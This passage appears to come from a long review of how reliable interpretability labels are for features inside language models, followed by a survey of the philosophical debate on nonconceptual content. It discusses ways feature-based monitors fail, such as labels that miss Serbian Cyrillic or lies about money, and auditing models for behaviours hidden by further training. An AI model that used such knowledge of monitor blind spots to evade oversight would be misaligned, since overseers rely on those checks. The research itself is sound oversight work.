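so the penalty falls by about 30% and the reconstruction is as good as before. The model itself may still represent the prefix in "state" just as it does in "station". The exception then belongs to the dictionary, and a label that described the feature perfectly would give a wrong impression of the model.

Such gaps could seriously mislead an auditor. If a feature for lying failed to activate on lies about money, an auditor who saw that it was inactive could conclude that a fraudulent sales pitch was honest. The small counts for Incoherent Splitting are only weak reassurance, because the experts compared only pairs of features with fairly similar directions. They would have missed a gap filled by a feature whose direction was less similar.

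Training can also combine several unrelated meanings in one unit, which researchers then call polysemantic. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that an explainer has difficulty describing such a neuron faithfully in a single pass, and they propose a system of several AI agents for the task. A single short label tends to cover only one of the meanings or to describe them all vaguely. Polysemantic units therefore usually need a longer description that lists their meanings, which may be quite ordinary. DECODE has no separate category for these units, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such units may not belong under Noisy Activation.

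### Labels that overstate a feature's range

An explainer may identify the right concept but describe the feature as responding to more cases than it does. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests for this error using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Software can convert one script into the other without loss, so a sentence's script can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences from news, teaching material and travel guides and prepared each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, checked by native speakers, and was paired with an unrelated sentence of similar length.

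The first test asked whether Gemma 3 27B has features that track meaning at all. For two sentences with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, Karne measured the overlap as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Averaged over the model's layers, the overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it have nothing in common except their meaning. Their overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Some features therefore do seem to follow meaning across languages.

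Karne then selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. If the label is right, such a feature should also be active on the Serbian version. But these features were inactive on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They were also inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian in Latin script, even though the two versions were letter-for-letter conversions. The gap grew in deeper layers, and labels from a second explainer led to the same result.

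The fourfold figure is an upper bound, as Karne notes, because the test used only features that were active on the English original, which favoured the English rewordings. This selection does not favour either Serbian script, so the smaller difference between the scripts is the more reliable result. The test also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the Serbian sentence would have counted as a miss.

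If a feature labelled "violent content" works well in English but poorly in Serbian Cyrillic, a monitor that relies on it will miss some violent Serbian text, and nothing in the label indicates this. Adding "mainly in English" can be enough to correct the label. But an explainer won't add those words if it sees only English passages, so the choice of passages is as much to blame as the explainer.

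### Faults that the scores miss

Even a label that is true of a feature may be true of many others. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measured it in the 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. One label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 layers.

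McCann expresses the loss in bits. For $N$ features, where label $a$ covers $n_a$ of them, a label supplies on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for nearly a third of the loss, since

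$$\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 \approx 0.93$$

The 82.1% figure is a poor guide to dictionaries in general. McCann pooled features from two models, and an overseer would not confuse a Gemma feature with a Pythia feature. Many of the labelled Gemma features also come from the same area, mostly grammar, where labels are bound to repeat. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not test any.

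The experts' private notes show that labels can collide even when words are available to distinguish the features. Beside features labelled "plural nouns", they wrote qualifications such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific and coding contexts". These details were easy to state but were missing from the labels. McCann proposes testing labels by giving the scorer pairs of texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature instead. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. With the suggested settings, this would take about 32 times as many calls to the scorer as ordinary detection scoring.

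An older criticism concerns what a feature does. In 2023, Huang and colleagues examined labels for neurons and found, in McCann's summary, that a high score did not necessarily predict the effect of intervening. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) have since explained mathematically why evidence about activity may leave the effect open, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify*. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ an output, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. If an intervention changes the activations by $\Delta(H)$, its average effect is approximately

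$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\nabla F(H)$ records how sensitive the output is to each number in the activations. Ordinary prompts provide information about $F$ only along the directions in which their activations vary. Steering may push in a direction outside that range. Two models that behave identically on every observed prompt could then react to the push in opposite ways.

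Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four combinations of model and SAE and compared two ways of predicting the effect. Predictions from the model's gradients (the sensitivities in the formula) got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from the statistical association between a feature's activity and the answer were right in only 17–35%. In an example they chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first by activity statistics hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. An explainer that sees only activating passages relies on the same kind of evidence as those statistics, so an overseer with even a perfect description of a feature's inputs may not know what happens when somebody turns the feature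 down. Researchers with access to the model can measure that directly.

A more basic problem is that even untrained models can produce good label scores. McCann reports that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained label scores similar to those for trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a good label score by itself cannot be evidence that a model has the concept the label uses. One likely explanation is that the features reflect patterns in the text. Different tokens produce different activations even in a random network, and a feature that is active on one particular word is easy to label.

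*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a well-known false positive in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis of its brain scan found regions that appeared to respond to emotion. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. McCann reports that a later study, by Korznikov and colleagues, again found random baselines that matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores. Interventions supply some of the evidence that label scores lack. For example, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude wrote about itself, an effect that a good label score could not have established.

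### The argument that most neurons are readable

Many of these faults come from the dictionary, and perhaps researchers do not need one. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the model's own neurons are mostly readable with modern tools. He treats the positive and negative activity of a neuron separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are "not yet understood". In the labelling project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

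Cammarata thinks that apparently muddled neurons develop in small, sensible steps. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An explainer given only the final neuron might report two unrelated meanings. The field's best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that it detected a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron always had a single content, which the label "V shape" describes.

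He concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity an auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on the technology of the period. But his tolerance for loosely related content may hide differences that an overseer cares about. A neuron that responds to both fraud and investigations of fraud could still count as having one main job.

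Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), tests the labels more directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons of another Qwen model and describe the results. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, since random text rarely contains the near misses that expose an overly broad label. Replacing the neuron with activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The team also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This result is impressive because a label that merely accompanied the true pattern would be a poor guide for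 writing new examples. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John. The inputs that activate this neuron seem muddled, but its effect on the output seems simple, and in this case a two-word label ("promotes 'John'") would be enough.

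Other researchers question how much these results show. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In a LessWrong forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used. An overseer most needs help when a model does something unexpected, so the labels should also be tested on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

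There may also be too many labels for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues reported that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activity they examined in their Qwen model while its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts are compatible with the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if all 286,000 labels were correct, they would not add up to an explanation that anyone could follow, because someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a lie or a refusal.

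Labels can be useful well before that point. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using automatic descriptions, the passages that activated each neuron most, and each neuron's outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training.

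### How to recognize content that words fit badly

None of DECODE's five categories is for features whose content can't be put into words. The experts chose Noisy Activation when they could see no pattern in the passages and the explainers disagreed. A feature that followed a strict rule would meet both conditions if neither the experts nor the explainers could put the rule into words. Some of the roughly 7,000 features classified as noisy in each expert's session could be of this kind, but the counts don't show how many.

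To isolate such a case, researchers would first need evidence other than a label that the feature is coherent. They could check whether a small network can learn to predict the feature's activity on new text, or whether the feature reappears when they train the dictionary again. The second check is demanding because nominally identical training runs can produce different sets of features, as they did in two studies McCann cites. Steering or ablating the feature would also have to change the model's output consistently. Otherwise the feature might be a by-product of the dictionary, like the well-scoring features of a random network.

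The researchers would then keep the feature fixed and try to improve its label by using stronger explainers, allowing longer descriptions, showing the feature's effects on the output, and including near misses among the test passages. If the labels improved, the earlier ones were poor for ordinary reasons. If the labels still predicted far less than the small network could, there would be a serious possibility that words fit the feature poorly. The explainers might also all miss the same things, because they are language models that learn from similar text.

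Cammarata's figures are a reason for caution here. The share of neurons that researchers could interpret rose from 1.7% to more than 90% in three years. The models and standards differ, but much of what once seemed unreadable could evidently be interpreted. It would make sense to apply the test to his remaining 2–4%, and also to the neurons that already have good descriptions. In the simulations by Tigges and colleagues, about a quarter of the repairable damage remained even where the descriptions worked best. The missing part may be detail that a longer description could supply, such as exactly how strongly the neuron responds to each passage, or it may be something that more words would not convey.

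## What nonconceptual content is and the arguments for it

Philosophers disagree about whether a mental state can represent something that its bearer has no concept of. Gareth Evans started the debate in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he proposed that the information the senses provide is nonconceptual. Later writers applied the idea to infants, to animals, and to stages of vision and language processing that people never become aware of. These unconscious stages are the closest of these cases to a feature inside an AI model. The debate is mostly about what the bearer needs to be in a state, not whether anyone could describe that state in words.

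The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003, last revised 2024) introduces nonconceptual content by contrast with belief. Suppose a woman believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that would be a bad report of her belief, because she doesn't think of her car that way. Many philosophers therefore accept a "conceptual constraint" that a report of what someone believes or says should use only concepts that the person has.

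Two ideas support the constraint: that the report should be faithful to how the person takes the world to be, and that how she takes it to be depends on her concepts. Nonconceptualists accept the first and reject the second, at least for some states. Conceptualists accept both, and most of them focus on conscious perception.

Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience* (1992) defines the term more exactly. A state has nonconceptual content if something can be in that state without having the concepts that "canonically characterise" its content. A canonical characterisation describes how the state presents the world. If thinking about Vienna is being in a certain brain state, a neuroscientist could describe the thought solely in terms of neurons, but that description would not be canonical, because the thought presents a city. Crane's simplest example, which is similar to the thermostat,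 is a tree whose 70 rings may represent its age although the tree has no concept of a year. A person does need that concept to believe that she is 70.

The definition uses the words "does not entail", so having the concept doesn't make a state conceptual. A paint chemist with a name for every shade may see them the same way as someone who has only the word "red". Similarly, a language model's ability to define deception would not show that a particular internal state depends on that ability.

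### What it takes to have a concept

Byrne remarks in *Perception and conceptual content* (2013) that an initial obstacle in this debate is understanding what the issue is. Much of the difficulty lies in the word "concept". On the least demanding view, a creature has the concept of a dog if it can tell dogs from other things. A richer view also requires it to understand what would count as grounds for judging that something is a dog. The most demanding view requires it to justify and defend the judgment, which probably rules out any creature that cannot talk. The less it takes to have a concept, the fewer states will turn out to be nonconceptual.

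Philosophers who follow Gottlob Frege treat concepts as the parts of a thought. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Peacocke (2001) uses Frege's test, by which two concepts differ if a person could rationally accept a thought containing one without accepting the same thought with the other in its place. For example, a square and a regular diamond are the same shape, but someone could rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, so the two concepts are different.

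Evans added a requirement he called the generality constraint. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, if a system that represents conceptual contents can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G, it must also be able to represent that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the road is icy can also think that the road is hot and that the kettle is icy. Evans explained this by saying that each thought draws on two separate abilities, one for thinking of the object and one for thinking of the property, and that each ability can be used in other thoughts.

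Evans contrasted this with how the brain works out where a sound comes from. The calculation uses the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, so to explain it, scientists have to say that the brain represents both quantities. They don't have to suppose that it could represent the speed of light or the distance between any other two things. The brain has the information for one purpose only, so on his view it doesn't have the concept of speed or of distance.

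*The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Crane reaches a similar view of concepts by considering inference. A person who believes that *a* is F, that *b* is F, and that *a* and *b* are different will tend to believe that there are at least two Fs. This makes sense only if the contents of the first two beliefs share an element, F. For Crane, concepts are the elements that explain such inferences, and having a concept means having a network of beliefs in which it plays this role. He argues that nobody could have just one belief about cheese, because a belief that cheese is nutritious wouldn't be about cheese unless the person also had other beliefs about it, such as that it is edible.

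### More shades than concepts

The most discussed argument for nonconceptual content concerns how finely people can distinguish colours. It runs as follows:

1. People can see differences between many more shades than they have colour concepts for.
2. When a person sees such a difference, the experience represents the particular shades.
3. So experiences represent shades for which the person has no concept.

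Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, gives the usual estimates. People can discriminate about ten million colours, and English has eleven basic colour words. On average, each word would have to cover about 900,000 shades. In bits, picking out one of ten million equally likely shades takes

$$\log_2 10^7 \approx 23.3$$

and a choice among eleven words supplies at most

$$\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$$

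The comparison is a little unfair, as Mandik points out, because people can combine concepts. Three scales for hue, saturation and brightness, with 216 steps each, would be enough:

$$216^3 = 10{,}077{,}696$$

Philippe Chuard objects that a person might see the shades without having the concept of saturation, or even some basic colour concepts. Mandik thinks Chuard asserts this without argument. His preferred version of the reply also requires less of the perceiver, because it relies on comparisons that ordinary people make, such as "more red than orange" or "darker than the one on the left".

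John McDowell gave a different reply in *Mind and World* (1994). Evans had considered only general concepts, such as those expressed by "red" and "lime". But a person looking at a sample can also think of its colour as "that shade". Philosophers call this a demonstrative concept, because it picks out its object by pointing. It is as fine-grained as the person's vision, and the person can have it without learning ten million words. McDowell and Bill Brewer, who defends a similar view, conclude that premise 1 is false once demonstrative concepts are counted.

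McDowell attached a condition to this. If a person could think of the shade only while looking at it, he wrote, one could doubt that she was using a concept at all. The ability has to last for at least a short time after the sample has gone. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, calls this the re-identification condition and turns it against McDowell:

1. To have a demonstrative concept of a shade, a person must be able to recognise the shade reliably after an interval, however short.
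2. A person can see that two shades differ without being able to recognise either of them afterwards.
3. So a person can experience a difference between shades without having a demonstrative concept of them.

Kelly imagines a subject who can always tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. An examiner then shows the subject one of the greens ten times, asking each time whether it is the shade that was on the left. The subject says yes five times and no five times. Something similar happens in paint shops when a customer chooses between two colour chips, drops them, and can't tell which one they preferred.

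Kelly thinks it is enough if such a person is conceivable, because McDowell claims that experience must be conceptual, not just that it usually is. Diana Raffman had made the point in 1995 as an empirical claim that people can discriminate far more finely than they can remember. Peacocke adds that a better memory would not help, because a person who sees a shade for the first time has nothing to recognise, yet the experience is as specific as any later one.

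Conceptualists can drop the re-identification condition. Brewer revised it in 2005, and Chuard argued in 2006 that no version of it is necessary. Kelly finds McDowell's reason for the condition weak but defends the condition with a different case. In it, a subject can tell a triangle from a square but, when shown the same triangle ten times, says only half the time that it is the earlier shape. Kelly thinks we cannot credit this subject with a concept of "that shape". The case is less decisive than he suggests, because the subject may have had the concept while looking and then lost it.

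A second reply is that the subject has a single experience of a difference, not two experiences of two shades. Kelly says he isn't sure how to answer this, but he suspects that people can also distinguish such differences without being able to recognise them later. Mandik's comparisons make the reply more plausible. Nearly everyone has and keeps the concept "darker than the one on the left", but it applies only when the two samples are together. So it wouldn't be surprising if people were good at telling shades apart side by side and bad at recognising them after a delay.

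In 2000, Richard Heck raised another objection to McDowell, which doesn't depend on memory. Heck argued that people can think "that shade" because they see the shade, so the seeing has to come first. Brewer answered that this wrongly treats the experience as a cause of the demonstrative thought, when seeing the colour consists in having a content that includes the concept "that shade". Peacocke grants that some demonstrative concepts last only as long as the experience. But he argues that each of them depends for its identity on the way the shade looks, so it can't be used to explain what looking that way amounts to. This objection is probably harder for McDowell to answer than the one about memory, because weakening the conditions for having a concept doesn't address it.

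The two sides also have to show different things. If everyone turned out to have a concept for every shade they see, the argument from shades would fail, but conceptualism would not follow, because the conceptualist has to show that people could not have the experience without the concept.

### How much a glance takes in

Some writers, including Heck, call the argument about shades the "richness" argument. Tye uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 to support a separate point, about the amount of detail in an experience. Sperling briefly flashed grids of letters at his subjects. They could report only a few of the letters, although they said they had seen more. When a tone after the flash signaled which row to report, they could name most of the letters in that row, whichever it was. They seemed to have briefly had information about nearly the whole grid, but lost it before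 they could report it all.

The argument from richness takes this as its first premise:

1. An experience can represent more details at once than the person can take up in thought.
2. If all its content were conceptual, the person would have to be applying a concept to each detail.
3. So some of its content is not conceptual.

Premise 2 is open to doubt because Sperling's subjects all had concepts of the letters. A conceptualist could say they applied those concepts to the whole grid and then forgot most of the result. Premise 1 is also disputed. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice large differences between two versions of a scene, which may mean they take in less than they think. Tye discusses these experiments as a challenge to richness.

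Fred Dretske described a related contrast between belief and perception that holds even for a single object. Someone can believe that there is a brown table in the next room without having any idea of its shape, but nobody with normal vision can see the table without also seeing its shape. Dretske calls perception "analog" because it never represents that the table is brown without representing more about the table as well. Experience can also be definite in another way that thought usually isn't. A person sees a door as a particular distance away without seeing it as any number of feet or metres away. A conceptualist could reply that the concepts "that shape" and "that distance" capture what the person sees, so these examples raise the dispute about demonstratives again.

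### Learners, infants and animals

People seem to learn some concepts by looking at examples. Peacocke considers a child who is learning what a pyramid is. Her experience of a pyramid must give her a good enough reason to apply the word, or she couldn't learn the concept from examples. But the experience can't already involve the concept "pyramid", since then she would have nothing to learn. Peacocke concludes that she sees the thing as pyramid-shaped before she has the concept. A conceptualist might answer that she sees it through simpler concepts, such as "pointed" and "flat-sided", but would then have to explain how she acquired those. Adina Roskies argues that without nonconceptual perception, the only way left to explain how we get observational concepts is to say that an implausible number of them are innate.

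The argument from infants and animals has a similar form:

1. Infants and many animals perceive the world in some of the same ways as human adults.
2. They lack the concepts needed to specify what they perceive.
3. So some of what adults perceive also has nonconceptual content.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke now regards this as the most important reason for accepting nonconceptual content. McDowell rejects premise 1, at least in the sense the argument requires. He accepts that animals are sensitive to their surroundings and have a "proto-subjectivity", but holds that a cat doesn't see a surface in front of it in exactly the sense that a person does. Peacocke finds this very hard to believe, and points out that the brain structures that support perception in the higher animals are similar to human ones in significant respects.

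Premise 2 depends heavily on what counts as having a concept. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenter then placed an object behind the screen. When the screen seemed to pass through the object, the infants' interest returned, which suggests that they had expected the hidden object to block it. Elizabeth Spelke takes such results as evidence that infants have an early concept of an object. A philosopher who accepts the generality constraint might accept the same observations but disagree with Spelke, because the infants seem able to use this ability only to track objects, not for other kinds of thinking. If having a concept requires only telling objects apart and acting accordingly, then any evidence that infants represent objects is also evidence that they have the concept, and the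 argument fails.

### The waterfall illusion

A person who stares at a waterfall for a while and then looks at the rocks beside it will see the rocks move, and yet they also seem to stay where they are. Crane (1988), in *The Waterfall Illusion*, based an argument on this effect:

1. The experience represents the same thing as moving and as not moving.
2. A state with conceptual content can't have an open contradiction as its content.
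3. So the experience doesn't have conceptual content.

The second premise comes from what people can believe. People may hold conflicting beliefs without noticing, but nobody consciously believes that a rock is both moving and not moving.

Hugh Mellor replied in the same year that the illusion comes from two mechanisms in the visual system, one that detects motion directly and one that registers whether a thing has changed its place. Their outputs normally match, but in the illusion each mechanism produces its own experience, and the two experiences conflict. Mellor also argued that the contradiction supports the opposite conclusion. For two contents to contradict each other, one must be the negation of the other, so "moving" must occur in both, and on his view that makes "moving" a concept. Crane (1988), in *Concepts in Perception*, agreed with much of this reply but kept his position.

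By 1992 Crane had developed a more general argument, in which the waterfall is only one example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to people who have measured both. Measuring the lines would normally correct a belief about their length, but it doesn't change how they look. People also don't infer one perception from another, as they do with beliefs. Since Crane holds that concepts are whatever explains the inferences among beliefs, he concludes that perceptions are not composed of concepts. Perceptions do have structure (a person who sees a brown rectangular table sees that it is brown), but it isn't the kind that supports reasoning. The argument depends on Crane's definition of a concept. McDowell can agree that experiences are not beliefs and still hold that both involve the same conceptual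 abilities.

### States that nobody is aware of

Theories of vision and of language describe many states that belong to a part of the mind or brain and not to the person as a whole. Philosophers call them subpersonal. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, includes states that represent zero-crossings. These are places in an image where the brightness changes most steeply, and they help the visual system to find edges. In linguistics, followers of Noam Chomsky credit speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammatical rules that most speakers could not state or even understand. The argument is short:

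1. These theories explain how people see and talk by means of states that represent zero-crossings, grammatical rules and the like.
2. Most people who are in such states have no concept of a zero-crossing, and lack many of the concepts in the rules.
3. So some of their states have nonconceptual content.

Subpersonal states are unconscious, and they are also cut off from the rest of what a person thinks. Somebody who reads Marr and acquires the concept of a zero-crossing doesn't see edges any differently, and the state that registers zero-crossings can't be used to think about anything else. This is a reply to an opponent who could say that the concepts are merely unconscious, as they are in many beliefs. The belief that the earth goes round the sun, for example, is conceptual even though it is unconscious most of the time.

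Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller went further in 2006 and argued that a state has nonconceptual content if and only if it comes from processing that a person's other knowledge can't influence. That seems too strict for conscious experience. In one experiment, people asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue, apparently because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish. Their knowledge of bananas seems to have affected the colour they saw. Fiona Macpherson points out that someone who had never heard of bananas could still have an experience of the same yellow, so the experience may be nonconceptual even though a concept helped to cause it.

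McDowell rejects premise 1, holding that subpersonal states only behave as if they had content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists and with several philosophical analyses of that practice. Other conceptualists can accept the argument, because their thesis is about conscious experience. This is therefore the least disputed argument for nonconceptual content. It is also the easiest to apply to a language model, because it doesn't assume that the system is conscious. It does require that the states really represent something, which a researcher would have to show for each feature.

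### Two versions of the thesis

In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck separates two claims that the early debate conflated. The state view says that a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts that specify its content. The content view says that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The state view doesn't imply the content view, at least not directly. A child and a physicist might both see that the cup is yellow, and the physicist might also believe it. Their perceptions and the belief would then have the same content, even though only the belief requires the concept "yellow".

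Most of the arguments above establish the state view at best.

| Argument | Claim it rests on | View it supports, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shades | People see shades they have no concept of | State view |
| Learning | People see pyramids before they have the concept | State view |
| Infants and animals | Creatures with few or no concepts perceive | State view |
| Subpersonal states | People are in states that represent things they have no concept of | State view |
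| Analog detail | Perception can't leave out what a belief can | Content view |
| Waterfall illusion | Perception can contain an open contradiction | Content view |

Evidence that some states can't be recombined as the generality constraint requires would also support the content view. Heck argues for this by analogy with temperature. Scientists measure temperature with real numbers because their order matches the order from cold to hot. Scientists could assign each temperature an arbitrary code, but the codes wouldn't explain why one object is hotter than another. Similarly, philosophers have reason to say that beliefs have structured contents because the structure helps explain why people who can think some thoughts can also think others. If perceptual states don't show that pattern, there is less reason to say that their contents have that structure.

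Some nonconceptualists argue that the two views are either both true or both false. José Luis Bermúdez asks what could explain why beliefs require concepts and perceptions don't, if their contents are of the same kind. A difference in content would be a natural explanation. Josefa Toribio argues that a description of a creature's state should be faithful to how the creature takes the world to be, and that a creature without concepts can't take the world to be a way that only concepts could capture.

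*Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, a post on the Brains philosophy blog, objects that both sides focus on whether a person has certain concepts, when they should focus on whether the person uses them. A person needs an address to open a German bank account, but the address isn't part of what is in the account. Likewise, being in a mental state might require having a concept but not using it. The post therefore defines a nonconceptual state as one that a person can be in without using all the concepts that specify its content. The companion post, *Yes, We Can*, uses this definition to argue for the content view. A woman who infers from "this cat is orange" and "cats are animals" that some animals are orange has to use the concept of a cat twice. A description of her beliefs must be detailed enough to show this if it is to explain why the inference is good. If seeing the cat doesn't involve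 using concepts, the content of her experience needn't have the same form and should instead reflect how the scene looks. But McDowell denies the argument's assumption that seeing doesn't involve using concepts.

### The conceptualist's own argument

Conceptualists do more than answer objections. Their main argument concerns how experience can justify belief:

1. Experiences give people reasons for their beliefs about the world.
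2. Only a state with conceptual content can give someone a reason.
3. So experiences have conceptual content.

A man who says he believes his cup is yellow because it looks yellow to him is giving his reason for the belief, not just its cause, and he can ask himself whether the reason is a good one. McDowell thinks he could not do this if the experience did not involve his concepts.

Heck points out that the argument counts against the content view but not the state view. If perceptions and beliefs can have the same content, a person can simply believe what she sees, whether or not seeing it required any concepts. Defenders of the content view have to reject premise 2. Peacocke does so by considering someone who asks, "Is its looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" The words "that way" express a concept, but they refer to a way of looking, which needn't be conceptual. A person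 can therefore examine the link between her experience and her judgment even if only the judgment is made up of concepts.

Peacocke also tries to explain why the link is a good one. The same figure can look symmetrical about lines through the middle of its sides, which gives a reason to judge that it is a square, or about lines through its corners, which gives a reason to judge that it is a regular diamond. Part of having the concept "square" is being ready to respond to the first appearance. Brewer doubts that this is enough, because a person has to appreciate her reason as a reason. He thinks that proposals like Peacocke's can explain this only by relying on foundationalism, a theory of knowledge with well-known difficulties. Peacocke replies that anyone who can ask whether a certain look is a reason to call something square already appreciates it in the required way, but the dispute remains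 unresolved.

### Content without any concepts

A person who lacks the concept of one shade still has thousands of other concepts. The autonomy thesis says that a creature could have states with nonconceptual content without having any concepts. Anyone who wants to use nonconceptual content to explain the behaviour of very simple animals needs something like this thesis.

Peacocke, who named the thesis, argued against it in 1992. He reasoned that a creature that represents places, rather than merely reacting to stimuli, must be able to recognise a place when it returns there. To do that, it has to combine what it perceives into a map of its surroundings and track its own position on the map. Peacocke thought it could not track its position without a basic concept of itself, so it would need at least one concept.

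Bermúdez challenged the last step in 1994. An animal that finds its way home has to register where it is in relation to other things, but he argued that it can do so from a "nonconceptual point of view", without thinking about itself. What it sees depends on where it stands, so its position can guide its route even if it never thinks about that position. Peacocke was unconvinced at first, but accepted the autonomy thesis in 2002.

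Peacocke still thinks that concepts add something. In 2001 he described a creature that can tell whether three things are in a straight line only by looking or by using its mental map. A child who has the concept of a straight line can also use a ruler, and will accept any other method that works. The child treats being in line as a fact about the world that people can find out in many ways. In his view, a state can represent an objective fact without its bearer thinking of the fact as objective, and only thinking of it as objective requires concepts. This is close to McDowell's view of what animals lack, although the two disagree about whether animals see as people do.

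### Where the debate stands

Neither side has won, but the disagreement has narrowed. McDowell has given up the claim that an experience has the content of a proposition, though he still holds that it involves conceptual abilities. His original strategy has new defenders, including Sascha Settegast, who argued in 2023 that thought and experience have the same contents but that thought gives them through language and experience through the senses. On the opposite side, Ned Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) uses nonconceptual content to distinguish perception from cognition. Other philosophers have extended the idea to smell, emotions and the rough sense of number and duration that people share with animals.

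The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that these uses may not have much in common. An explanation of an early stage of vision might not help explain a conscious experience of red, even if both the stage and the experience count as nonconceptual. The entry also says that philosophers need a much clearer view of what it is to have a concept before they can judge how important nonconceptual content is.

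At present the state view has better support than the content view. A conceptualist who rejects the state view altogether has to credit everyone with an enormous number of concepts that may last only a moment, deny that animals see in the sense that people do, and treat talk of representations in theories of vision as non-literal. Each of these positions has able defenders, but together they are a lot to accept. The case for the content view is weaker because it depends either on the few arguments that address content directly or on a disputed inference from the state view.

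## Whether nonconceptual content can be put into words

It is tempting to conclude that if a state has nonconceptual content, nobody can say what the content is. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The bearer of the state lacks the concepts needed to specify its content.
2. Only concepts that the bearer has can specify that content.
3. So nobody can specify it.

The second premise is false, as zero-crossings in theories of vision show. Few people have the concept of a zero-crossing, but vision scientists can state the content exactly. If $I(x)$ is the brightness along a line across an image, a zero-crossing is a point where the second derivative $I''(x)$ changes sign.

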